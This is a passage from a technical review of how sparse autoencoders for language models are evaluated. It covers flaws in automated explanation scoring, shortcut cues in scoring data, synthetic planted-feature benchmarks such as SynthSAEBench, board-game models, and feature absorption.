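| Misses half | 2 of 4 | 0 of 10 | 86% | 75% |
| Two false alarms | 4 of 4 | 2 of 10 | 86% | 90% |
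| Picks everything | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 29% | 50% |

A score of 86% can therefore mean that the description covers only half of the latent's activations, or that it covers all of them and a bit more. An SAE that averages 80% is less than a third of the way from the 71% floor to a perfect score. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated interpretability often fails to distinguish between SAE designs, and the narrow range of most scores probably contributes to this.

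In Paulo and colleagues' balanced tests, explanations assigned to latents at random had a median detection score of 0.51, about what chance would give. The latents' own explanations had a median of 0.74.

Accuracy on a balanced test set doesn't carry over to ordinary text, where the latent may rarely fire. If a judge accepts 95% of activating texts and 5% of the others, its balanced accuracy is 95%. But if the latent fires in one text out of 10,000, only about one in 530 of the texts the judge accepts will activate it. The description may therefore be far too broad, with little effect on its balanced score.

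Choosing the non-activating texts at random also makes the sorting too easy. Hardly any would contain the word "stop", so if a latent activates on "stop" only after "don't", describing it as activating on any "stop" would do about as well as the correct description. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing the non-activating texts from those that activate latents with similar decoder directions. They also cite work in which many descriptions did not distinguish between such latents.

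### Low recall

A judge could sort all 14 windows correctly even if the latent fails to fire on most instances of the concept in its description. The four activating windows come from places where the latent fired, and the other ten aren't chosen to include places where it should have fired but didn't.

The wedding latent with a recall of 0.4 shows how little this affects the score. In a corpus of a million tokens, it is inactive on 600 of the 1,000 wedding tokens. At most 1.3% of all 21-token windows contain one of those 600, so a sample of ten random windows has at most about a 12% chance of including such a window. If it does, the judge loses only one point out of 14 for predicting that the latent fires there.

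A sensitivity test has to start from the concept. The experimenter finds or writes new texts that fit the latent's description, runs them through the model and counts how many activate the latent. Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-2 neurons. Paulo and colleagues mention related methods by Singh and colleagues (2023) and Kopf and colleagues (2024), in which a model writes texts that should activate a unit and the experimenter measures how strongly they activate it.

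A latent may score low in a sensitivity test because it fails to fire on real instances of its concept or because its description is too broad. For example, if a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" but is described as "the word 'stop'", the test will make a precise latent look unreliable. Sentences that a model writes for the test may also differ from the ones in which the concept normally appears.

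Paulo and colleagues define "sensitivity" differently, as the share of activating texts that a scorer recognises from the explanation. This is a property of the explanation, and it can be high even when the latent has poor recall.

### Several meanings in one latent

An explanation can have a high detection score even if the latent has no single meaning. Paulo and colleagues examined a latent whose strongest activations were all on texts about buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects. An explanation based on those texts scored 0.74. A second explanation, based on the whole activation range, added "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character, and scored 0.93. The second explanation is better, but it describes a set of words that look alike, plus a few related to cushions and zones. Any description that predicts where the latent fires scores well on detection, even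 if it is a list of unrelated things.

A test may also contain no examples of the latent's second meaning. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens in total. It would probably never fire in a small random sample of text, so a description that mentions only Socrates would appear perfect, as would any other description that led the judge to answer no every time.

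SAEBench always includes activating windows, so it avoids the extreme version of this problem. But if 90% of the activating windows concern Socrates, and the four in the test are a fair sample of them, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that all four concern Socrates. If one is about Los Angeles and the judge rejects it, the score is still 13/14, or 93%. The test is even less likely to include a Los Angeles window if the latent fires more weakly on Los Angeles, because two of the four windows come from the very top of the latent's activation range.

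Zhang and Wang propose a harder task called DAME. The judge gets three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range, and has to rank them by activation using only the description. Guessing gets the order right one time in six. They tested the task on 80 synthetic latents, each with a correct description and a wrong one that swapped the causes of high and middling activation. The correct description scored higher for all 80 latents under DAME, but for at most 22 under yes/no scoring. The comparison somewhat favors DAME, because both descriptions agree on when the latent fires, and a yes/no test measures only that.

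They also object to giving every latent the same weight in an average. They define a latent's *dominance* on an input as its share of the total activation:

ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) ÷ (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … )

In the typical SAE Zhang and Wang examined, the ten latents that fired most often, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input. They evaluated over 600 SAEs and sorted each one's latents into quarters by average dominance. The judge ranked all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The most dominant quarter did worse in 65% of the SAEs. The gap was larger in BatchTopK SAEs, with 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant, but there was no significant difference in Gated and JumpReLU SAEs.

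The average gap is small, but it persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer explanations and when they matched latents by how often they fired. They describe the dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, but they measured shares of the SAE's activation. A latent can have a large activation without affecting the output much. Still, an average over 1,000 randomly chosen latents is weak evidence about the few that make up much of any given reconstruction, and those are the latents a researcher is most likely to come across.

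### Duplicated latents

An interpretability score for single latents can't show that two of them are duplicates. If an SAE contained twenty copies of a highly interpretable latent, they would all score well and raise the average.

Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

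Some of these pairs had similar decoder directions but fired in different places, a pattern that Zhang and Wang call *sharding*. In their example, from an SAE with about 65,000 latents trained on the small model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but in the sample they fired 316 and 57 times and only seven times together. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations in places where neither latent was active, the two changed the output in nearly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the changes.

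These two latents have matching effects on the output, which suggests that the SAE may have split one thing in two according to context, although a single pair is only an illustration. Each latent could still have an accurate description, "definite articles" for one and "possessives" for the other, and score well on detection. Someone who relied on the descriptions would therefore conclude that the model represents two things.

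### Scoring items without reading the explanation

Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that a scorer can often get the correct answer without using the explanation, because of how researchers construct the test items.

The main dataset was a set of fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents. It covered 500 randomly chosen latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small, with 20 activating and five non-activating texts for most of them. The software had cut each activating text to 17 tokens around the latent's peak activation, so the peak was on the ninth token in 91.3% of these texts. Chen tested a rule that accepted a text whenever its ninth token was marked. The rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring.

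Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to guess the version. The version affects where the marks fall in the non-activating texts. With those marks placed at random instead, the rule's score dropped to 0.880, and it no longer beat the language models in significantly more than half the runs. A second rule, which avoids this problem by using only the number of marks, scored 0.969. Activating texts had 1.9 marks on average, and the others had 3.6.

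Chen also gives a formula for the best that any such rule can do:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the marks are distributed in the two kinds of text. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. In the current version of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, every non-activating text has a mark at one particular position, and only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there. Rejecting every text with that mark gives a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.957 + 1), or about 0.98. If the software gave non-activating texts the same pattern of marks as activating ones, TV would be 0 and no rule based on marks alone could have a balanced accuracy above 0.5. Chen worked out this remedy but did not build it. SAEBench doesn't have the problem, because its judge sees the windows without marks.

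OpenAI's simulation data contain a similar clue, because the files list each neuron's five most activating excerpts first. Predicting activity throughout those five gives a correlation of 0.227, higher than the 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations of the same 400 neurons. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this clue.

It is harder to tell whether the judges on Neuronpedia exploited the marks. For each of three judges, Chen found only 16 items on which the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer. The judges got most of these right, accepting nine or ten of the 11 activating texts without a mark on the ninth token and rejecting all five non-activating texts with one. They were somewhat more accurate on latents where counting marks worked well, which might mean that they used the count or just that some latents are easier.

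Chen then trained a scorer to find out how much it could learn from such data without explanations. The scorer, a small text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, read an explanation followed by a text and predicted which tokens the latent would fire on. Chen trained it on the stored texts of 360 latents and tested it on 100 others. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.526 with the true activations. A second copy, trained the same way but with the explanation always left blank, reached 0.438, or 83% as high.

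Chen also ran a preregistered test in which the copy trained with explanations received a blank one instead. It kept only 12% of its score, well below the 50% that Chen had set as the threshold for a shortcut. The two results are compatible, because a model trained with explanations may fail without them even if it could have learned to do the task without them from the start. The 83% also shouldn't be read as the share of an ordinary judge's score that comes from shortcuts. The copy trained on blanks could still read the text, so it may have learned which kinds of token tend to activate latents in general, as well as where the peak usually is.

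Finally, Chen removed the clue about position by cutting new 64-token windows from web text for 49 of the latents, with the peak at a random place. The trained scorer's score fell from 0.526 to 0.193. Two general-purpose models did simulation on the same windows, and both were clearly using the explanations. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019.

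Jev's scores were higher on the Neuronpedia texts, at 0.478, but it ranked the latents in a similar order on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. By the criteria Chen set in advance, this did not show that the clue distorts rankings. The comparison doesn't rule out a moderate distortion, because it involved one scorer and 49 latents from one SAE, and the new windows differed from the old in length and in their mix of texts. For now, such scores seem more trustworthy for comparing latents within one test than as absolute levels. For example, a fuzzing score of 0.84 means little when counting marks gets 0.97. Chen recommends publishing every result alongside the best score that a rule can get without the explanation, which would take little work.

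### Intruder detection and example embedding

Another way to keep a bad explanation from affecting the score is to score the latent without one. Paulo and Belrose did this with intruder detection, in which a reader picks out the one text in five that doesn't activate a latent. They also gave the task to language models to run it on a large scale.

All four activating texts come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, and the test covers each tenth in turn. The intruder activates other latents but not this one. The activating texts have marks on the tokens where the latent is active, and the intruder has marks on randomly chosen tokens. The intruder has as many marks as the activating texts have on average, rounded down, which should remove most of the clue that Chen found in the number of marks. However, Chen did not examine this test, and the random marks could still give an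 intruder away if they fall on unlikely tokens.

Paulo and Belrose compared people and models at intruder detection on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with human accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's had a correlation of 0.64, and it got only 27% right, so the task needs a fairly capable judge. Across the same latents, human accuracy at intruder detection correlated less strongly with fuzzing (0.69) and detection (0.50) than with Claude's accuracy. This comparison is biased towards intruder detection, because the people and the models were doing the same task.

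The human scores are also rough. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves, with 10 to 20 sets of texts for most latents. With 15 sets, a latent that a person can recognise 65% of the time will typically score about 12 percentage points too high or too low by chance. Paulo and Belrose did better than the models on most latents, which suggests that the models weren't relying on patterns too obscure for a person to notice.

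*Example embedding* is a cheaper version that needs only a small embedding model, in this case one with 22 million parameters. It takes a new text and calculates

Δ = average similarity to texts of its own kind − average similarity to texts of the other kind

The two kinds are activating and non-activating texts, and Δ should be positive if the activating texts resemble one another. Paulo and Belrose summarise the results for each latent as an AUROC. The correlation between this AUROC and human accuracy at identifying intruders was only 0.48. They attribute this to the model's size and to its comparing whole passages, when often only a single marked token matters and the model cannot identify it as important.

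Removing the explanation doesn't help with recall or with duplicates, because the test still takes one latent at a time and starts from texts in which it fired. A latent with two meanings can also score well. Suppose half of a latent's activating texts mention Socrates, half mention Los Angeles, and the intruder is about cooking. Half the time, the four activating texts will split two and two or all be of one kind, and the cooking text will stand out. Otherwise they will split three to one, and the reader must guess between the cooking text and the only activating text on its topic. The reader would be right about 75% of the time, which is better than the human average of 65% in the study.

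## Tests on synthetic data with planted features

Explanation scores and sorting tests measure legibility. To measure recovery, researchers need to know the true features, so they build artificial activation vectors from features they choose. They pick a set of directions, and for each sample they select a few at random, multiply each by a strength and add them up. They then train an SAE on millions of these sums without giving it the directions, and compare its latents with the planted features.

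The approach grew out of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, in which training determined the feature directions. Also in 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge planted the directions in advance and tested whether an SAE could find them (*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*). Researchers in dictionary learning, the older field that SAEs come from, had tested their methods on similar data for years.

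Most of these experiments were small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that many used fewer than ten independent features, and that the results were hard to compare because each paper tended to use its own synthetic data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues add that earlier studies typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models often have 32 to 256 times as many latents as dimensions. Both groups tried to make the test harder in their 2026 papers.

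### Measuring recovery

The *maximum cosine similarity* of a planted feature is its similarity to the closest decoder direction:

recovery of feature i = max over j of cos(dᵢ, wⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the direction of planted feature i and wⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. Researchers report the average over all features or the share of features above a cut-off such as 0.8.

With this measure, one latent can count as the closest match for several features. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) rules that out by pairing latents with features one to one. Out of all possible pairings, it uses the one with the highest total similarity:

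MCC = (sum of |cos(dᵢ, wⱼ)| over the matched pairs) ÷ min(L, N)

L is the number of latents and N is the number of features. Despite its name, the MCC is an average of cosine similarities, not correlations.

Neither measure depends on when the latent fires. To test that, researchers match each latent to its closest feature, compute the latent's F1 score as a detector of that feature, and average the scores over all latents.

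For example, suppose an experimenter plants three perpendicular features, A, B and C. Each has strength 1 and is active on 100 of 1,000 samples, and no two are ever active together. An SAE with three latents ends up with these cosine similarities:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Latent 1 is a blend of A and B, and latents 2 and 3 both point along C. The maximum cosine similarities for A, B and C are 0.8, 0.6 and 1, which average 0.8. The MCC matches each feature to a different latent, so latent 1 goes with A, latent 2 with C, and latent 3 with B. Latent 3 has zero similarity to B, so the MCC is (0.8 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.6.

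Now suppose latent 1 fires whenever A or B is active. As a detector of A, it has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. If latent 2 fires on 60 of the C samples and latent 3 on the other 40, both have a precision of 1, but their F1 scores are 0.75 and 0.57. The average F1 across the three latents is 0.66.

This SAE has recovered one of three directions. Yet its explained variance (the share of the data's variation that the reconstruction reproduces) is 0.63 if each active latent takes the value that best fits the sample. Latent 1 can reproduce much of A and some of B, even though it matches neither.

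### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench in February 2026 as a standard version of the test. It has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, and its data imitate several properties that features in a language model probably have. The software makes each activation vector as follows:

1. Before any sampling, it draws the feature directions at random and then adjusts them slightly to reduce their overlap. The average feature still has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.
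2. For each sample, it draws one random number per feature from a bell curve, with weak correlations between the numbers. Feature i is switched on if its number exceeds a threshold, which depends on how often that feature should fire.
3. It enforces a hierarchy on 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. Each tree starts from one general feature and branches into four at each of three levels. A feature can be active only if its parent is, in the way that "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one of four siblings can be active at once.
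4. It gives each active feature a strength, which averages between 4 and 5 and rises with the strength of the parent.
5. It adds up the directions, each multiplied by its strength, and adds a constant vector.

The firing frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few features are common and most are rare, as with words in a text. They range from 0.05% to 40% of samples, and an average of 34 features are active per sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the amount of overlap to match their estimate for a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

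The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, so at most a quarter of the features can have a latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately made it too narrow because they assume SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. They trained five designs on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five random starts per setting. Training one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 processor, so this many repetitions are practical.

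Matryoshka SAEs had the best average F1 of the designs tested, at about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a supervised probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, and these probes had an average F1 of 0.974. A linear classifier can therefore detect the common features almost perfectly from the activation vectors, but the SAEs' latents don't make full use of the information there.

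The comparison somewhat favours the probes. They had labels, and each probe's threshold was chosen to maximise its F1, whereas an SAE latent counted as active at any value above zero. Better thresholds for the latents might close part of the gap, but they would not correct the latents' directions, which were also imperfect. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the same data and found MCCs between 0.56 and 0.79.

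As L0 rises, the latents fire more often, so recall goes up and precision goes down. Chanin found that for most designs, F1 peaks at a particular L0 and then falls, while the MCC stays high. A latent can point in nearly the right direction and still fire on many samples where its feature is absent. Recovery requires both the direction and the firing to match, so neither F1 nor MCC is enough by itself.

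### Better reconstruction, worse recovery

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 on SynthSAEBench but reconstructed the data poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best of the five designs but scored poorly on recovering the planted features.

A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses latents one at a time, without a separate encoder. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left, for k steps in total. An ordinary SAE calculates all its latents in one step, so it cannot choose one latent to correct the error left by another.

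That ability to correct errors improves reconstruction but may harm recovery of the planted features. If the latent for an active feature points slightly the wrong way, subtracting its contribution leaves a small remainder. With thousands of overlapping directions, another latent will probably point roughly along that remainder, and adding it reduces the error even if its own feature is not active. This weakens the training signal that would correct the first latent's direction.

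Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by changing the number of dimensions from 768 to values between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. For the other designs, more overlap lowered explained variance, as expected for a harder problem. For Matching Pursuit SAEs, it raised explained variance but lowered MCC and F1. They conclude that these SAEs fit the overlap itself. This is one of the paper's more convincing results because the experiment varies the suspected cause directly, which nobody can do in a trained language model.

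Stronger correlations between features also raised the explained variance of most designs while slightly lowering F1. In both cases, judging the SAEs by reconstruction would have led to the wrong conclusion about which conditions or designs were better. The designs ranked in broadly the same order when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the firing frequencies or the depth of the hierarchy. But when they made the strength of each feature vary a lot from sample to sample, the original ReLU design had the best MCC, which they could not explain.

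### The synthetic test in *Sanity Checks*

Korznikov and colleagues used simpler data but packed the features much more tightly, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The features fired independently, with no hierarchy, and an average of 20 were active per sample. The researchers gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs.

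In one version, all the features were equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of them. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

Chance explains little of this result. If the latents had random directions, the average feature would have a maximum cosine similarity of about 0.35, and a value above 0.8 would be extremely unlikely. The three failing designs must have learned something that reconstructs the data. A plausible explanation is that 20 latents chosen from 3,200 can approximate a list of 100 numbers fairly well even when none of them matches a feature.

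In the other version, feature frequencies ranged from about 6% of samples to three in a million. The explained variance was about 0.71 for all four designs, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, although Matryoshka SAEs found a few more moderately common features and missed some of the most common ones.

The 7–9% figure counts every feature equally, which makes the result look worse than it does by other measures. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. If the SAEs recovered features strictly in order of frequency, even these low recovery rates would cover most of the activations in a typical sample. That would be enough for someone summarising ordinary text, but not for someone searching a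 model for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

Explained variance was the same when an SAE recovered 43% of the planted features as when it recovered 7–9%, so a researcher could not have told from the reconstructions alone which SAE had found more of them.

### Why the two studies rank the designs differently

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on the SynthSAEBench data. They report explained variance (EV) and the average maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) at two values of k, the target L0:

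| Design | EV, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 20 | EV, k = 100 | MMCS, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK came first and Matryoshka last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka SAEs the best at recovery on the same data. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, but comparing their methods suggests some likely causes.

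The results conflict on whether Matryoshka SAEs do better or worse than BatchTopK and JumpReLU. They don't directly conflict on TopK, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested BatchTopK instead.

One possible cause is width, the number of latents. Korznikov and colleagues do not state the width they used on these data, but it was probably more than 4,096, unless their average leaves out some features. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 nearly perpendicular features, each latent would have to be the closest match for four features on average. The best direction for matching four perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each, so the average could not reach 0.825. Width could easily affect the ranking, because Matryoshka training favours general features, which should help most when there are too few latents to cover all the features.

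The two studies also scored recovery differently. The MCC of a 4,096-latent SAE averages over 4,096 matched pairs, so it excludes the unmatched features. An average of maximum similarities may include all the rare features, and it doesn't penalise duplicated latents.

Differences in training probably matter at least as much. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data. They also trained Matryoshka SAEs with an extra loss to revive latents that had stopped firing, and calculated it separately for each nested portion. Matryoshka SAEs did worse with the standard version of this loss, especially at low L0. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their simpler experiment.

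With the same latents, keeping the largest values across a batch should generally reconstruct the data about as well as keeping a fixed number on every sample. But the table also shows that at k = 20, BatchTopK's explained variance was 0.10 lower than TopK's, probably because training got stuck on a poor solution. If so, the low recovery scores result from this way of training BatchTopK SAEs rather than from the design itself.

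Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found more evidence that training can stop well short of the best solution. Some planted features fired only when certain others did. In theory, the SAE's objective can favour merging such features into one latent, and Plascencia wanted to find out when this happens. None of the 200 training runs produced a merger or recovered all the features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median best cosine similarity was only 0.5–0.7, against a criterion of 0.95, and about ten times too many latents were active. The solution that would minimise the loss was therefore a poor guide to the one training found, although the runs covered only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, and others might work better.

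Neither ranking is yet a reliable guide to which design recovers features best. Settling this would require testing both groups' training methods on the same data, with the same width and the same metrics.

### How close the test is to the limit of sparse recovery

With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, the directions overlap so much that one might suspect the *Sanity Checks* test of being simply too hard.

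Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review the relevant theory in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose k features out of N are active, and the feature directions are already known. Methods that search for a sparse solution can work out which features are active if the number of dimensions is at least

constant × k × ln(N ÷ k)

For the *Sanity Checks* data, k × ln(N ÷ k) is 20 × ln(160), or about 101, and there are 100 dimensions. For SynthSAEBench, it is 34 × ln(482), or about 210, and there are 768 dimensions. If the constant were 1, the *Sanity Checks* data would be right at the limit, and SynthSAEBench would have more than three times the required number of dimensions. Such guarantees usually have a constant above 1, which would put the *Sanity Checks* data beyond the limit.

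An ordinary SAE's encoder takes one linear reading per latent and applies a threshold, which requires more dimensions than running a search for each sample. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear map to work on every possible combination of active features, the number of dimensions must grow nearly in proportion to k². Again leaving out the constants, k² is 400 for the *Sanity Checks* data and 1,156 for SynthSAEBench, so both tests have too few dimensions by this standard. But the supervised probes, which are also linear, did well on SynthSAEBench. The requirement covers the worst possible combinations, and most samples are easier.

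Suppose all active features have strength 1 and an encoder row points exactly along its feature. When that feature is active, the reading is 1 plus interference from the other active features. With k active features in D dimensions, the interference typically has a size of about √(k ÷ D), which is 0.45 for the *Sanity Checks* data and 0.21 for SynthSAEBench.

The difference matters because so many features are inactive. In the *Sanity Checks* data, interference alone would push about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features above a reading of 1 in each sample, twice the number of active features. In SynthSAEBench, interference would push one inactive feature above 1 about once in 60 samples. So in the *Sanity Checks* test, even an SAE with perfect directions would have a poor F1 if its encoder simply projected the input onto those directions.

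However, TopK found 99.9% of the directions in the version with equal frequencies, so the data contained enough information to find them. Training can average out the interference over many samples, so the difficulty of reading a single sample doesn't by itself explain why other designs failed. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its fixed limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

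The test measured recovery only by direction, so TopK's 99.9% does not mean that its latents fired at the right times. Because the test is so close to the limit, small differences in training may have large effects on recovery. The test is good for checking whether reconstruction guarantees recovery, but less good for predicting how badly a given design would do in a model with thousands of dimensions.

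### Models whose variables are partly known

Some researchers compromise between artificial vectors and ordinary language models by studying a real network on a task so restricted that they can work out much of what the network must represent.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) evaluated SAEs against the board states of chess and Othello. Replaying the moves of a chess game shows where every piece stands, so a property such as "there is a knight on F3" has a correct label at each point in the game. An experimenter can then check whether some latent fires exactly when the property holds.

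The activations in this test come from a trained network, so the experimenter doesn't have to assume that features are fixed directions or guess how much they overlap. But the labels describe the board, and the network may represent the board differently. For example, it might encode whether a piece belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black or white. A latent that matched this variable perfectly would look like a poor detector of black pieces. The test therefore measures how accurately latents detect properties that are likely to be useful for the network's task. The results are evidence that the autoencoder recovered the network's features only if the network represents those properties in the same form as the labels.

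In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used a task called indirect object identification. Given text such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". The task depends on only a few variables, such as which names appear, their order, and which one is repeated. They used labelled examples to build a supervised dictionary, which assigns directions to variables chosen in advance, as a benchmark for SAEs.

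Such a dictionary helps to interpret a failure. If it describes the activations well and an SAE does not, the SAE didn't fail because the variables lack usable directions. Unlike planted features, though, the dictionary isn't ground truth, because it depends on the researchers' hypothesis about which variables matter. An SAE could differ from it because the SAE has mixed up the variables, or because the model divides the task up differently. Both kinds of test also cover only a small set of concepts, which a person had to think of beforehand.

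### What the results imply for language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. The data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction, and they argue that an SAE that fails under such favourable conditions has little chance of succeeding on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that more realistic data would only make the problem harder.

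This argument works for assumptions that make synthetic data easier than real data, such as features being fixed directions, but synthetic data can also be harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions would overlap less than the planted features in SynthSAEBench do. The *Sanity Checks* features overlap far more, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.37 between each feature and its closest neighbour. If a large language model has more room for its features, an SAE might do better on it than on the synthetic data. SynthSAEBench has correlations and a hierarchy that the *Sanity Checks* data lack, but also much less interference, so one can't rank the two tests by realism and assume that the more realistic one is harder.

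A single failure on synthetic data is enough to refute a general rule, even if the data don't closely resemble real activations. An SAE can have high explained variance and still fail to recover the planted features, even when those features are independent and the SAE has the right width and L0. High explained variance alone is therefore not enough to establish that latents found in a language model are real concepts.

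It is less certain what goes wrong in real SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that their benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language models: supervised probes beat latents, Matryoshka SAEs do well on downstream tests despite poor reconstruction, and raising L0 increases recall but lowers precision. They infer that the bottleneck lies in SAE designs and training, not in the representation hypothesis. Their results show that designs and training are sufficient to cause such failures, but a language model might also have features that are not single directions, which could help produce some of the same patterns.

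Success on planted features carries over to language models even less well. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations, where TopK versions with partly random, frozen weights scored about as well as fully trained ones. They call the advantage an artefact of the simplified data, although TopK also came first in their run on SynthSAEBench. The tests on real activations did not measure recovery, so TopK might still recover more features in a language model even if the usual scores don't show it, but there is currently no way to check.

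The researchers also had information about their synthetic data that nobody has about a language model, and this made the tests fair. Korznikov and colleagues could set the width and L0 to their true values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew how far their SAEs fell short of the full number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit that they don't know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the overlap realistically, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. They suggest building synthetic data under rival hypotheses about how models represent things, then comparing how SAEs train on each kind with how they train on a language model. A close match might help rule out some of the hypotheses, but it would not identify the model's features.

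## Three ways training pulls latents away from the planted features

SAEs often miss planted features even when they reconstruct the data well. One reason is that the training loss can be lower for wrong latents than for right ones, which is easy to check by hand with only two features. Researchers have described three such distortions. The pressure for sparsity causes absorption, having too few latents causes hedging, and letting too few latents be active at once causes a third kind of mixing.

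### Absorption

Suppose a general feature, such as "starts with S", is present on 10% of tokens. A specific feature, such as "is the word 'short'", is present on 2% of tokens and never occurs without the general one. These percentages are illustrative. The features have perpendicular unit vectors g and s as their directions, and each has strength 1 when present. So 8% of tokens have the activation vector g, 2% have g + s, and the remaining 90% have zero.

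A correct SAE gives each feature its own latent, and an average of 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 latents are active per token (the L0). Suppose the specific latent's decoder direction becomes g + s and the general latent's encoder row becomes g − s. When both features are present, the general latent's reading is 1 − 1 = 0, and the specific latent supplies both directions. The reconstruction is still perfect, but only one latent fires on these 2% of tokens, so L0 falls to 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. The general latent's precision is still 100%, but it misses every instance of "short", which lowers its recall to 0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 80%.

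Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that an L1 penalty favours it at every intermediate stage. If a fraction δ of the general direction has moved into the specific latent, the penalty is proportional to

0.08 + 0.02 × (2 − δ)

This total falls steadily from 0.12 to 0.10 as δ goes from 0 to 1, while the reconstruction error stays at zero. The proof allows the merged decoder direction to be longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, the specific latent has to fire at √2 instead of 1, and the total at full absorption is 0.108, which is still below 0.12.

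Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on four planted features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature could fire only alongside a general one that was five times as common, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two features. Two changes to the data produced *partial absorption*, in which the general latent still fires on the shared tokens but too weakly. Its activation there was 0.22 instead of 1 when the strength of the general feature varied, and 0.67 when the specific feature occurred by itself 5% of the time. BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty but also absorb features, because using one fewer latent on one token leaves one more for reconstructing another token.

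### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using the first letter of a word, a concept with reliable labels. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and trained a probe for each letter on the activations at that word. They then compared the probes with the best-matching latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, and found that no SAE matched the probes' F1.

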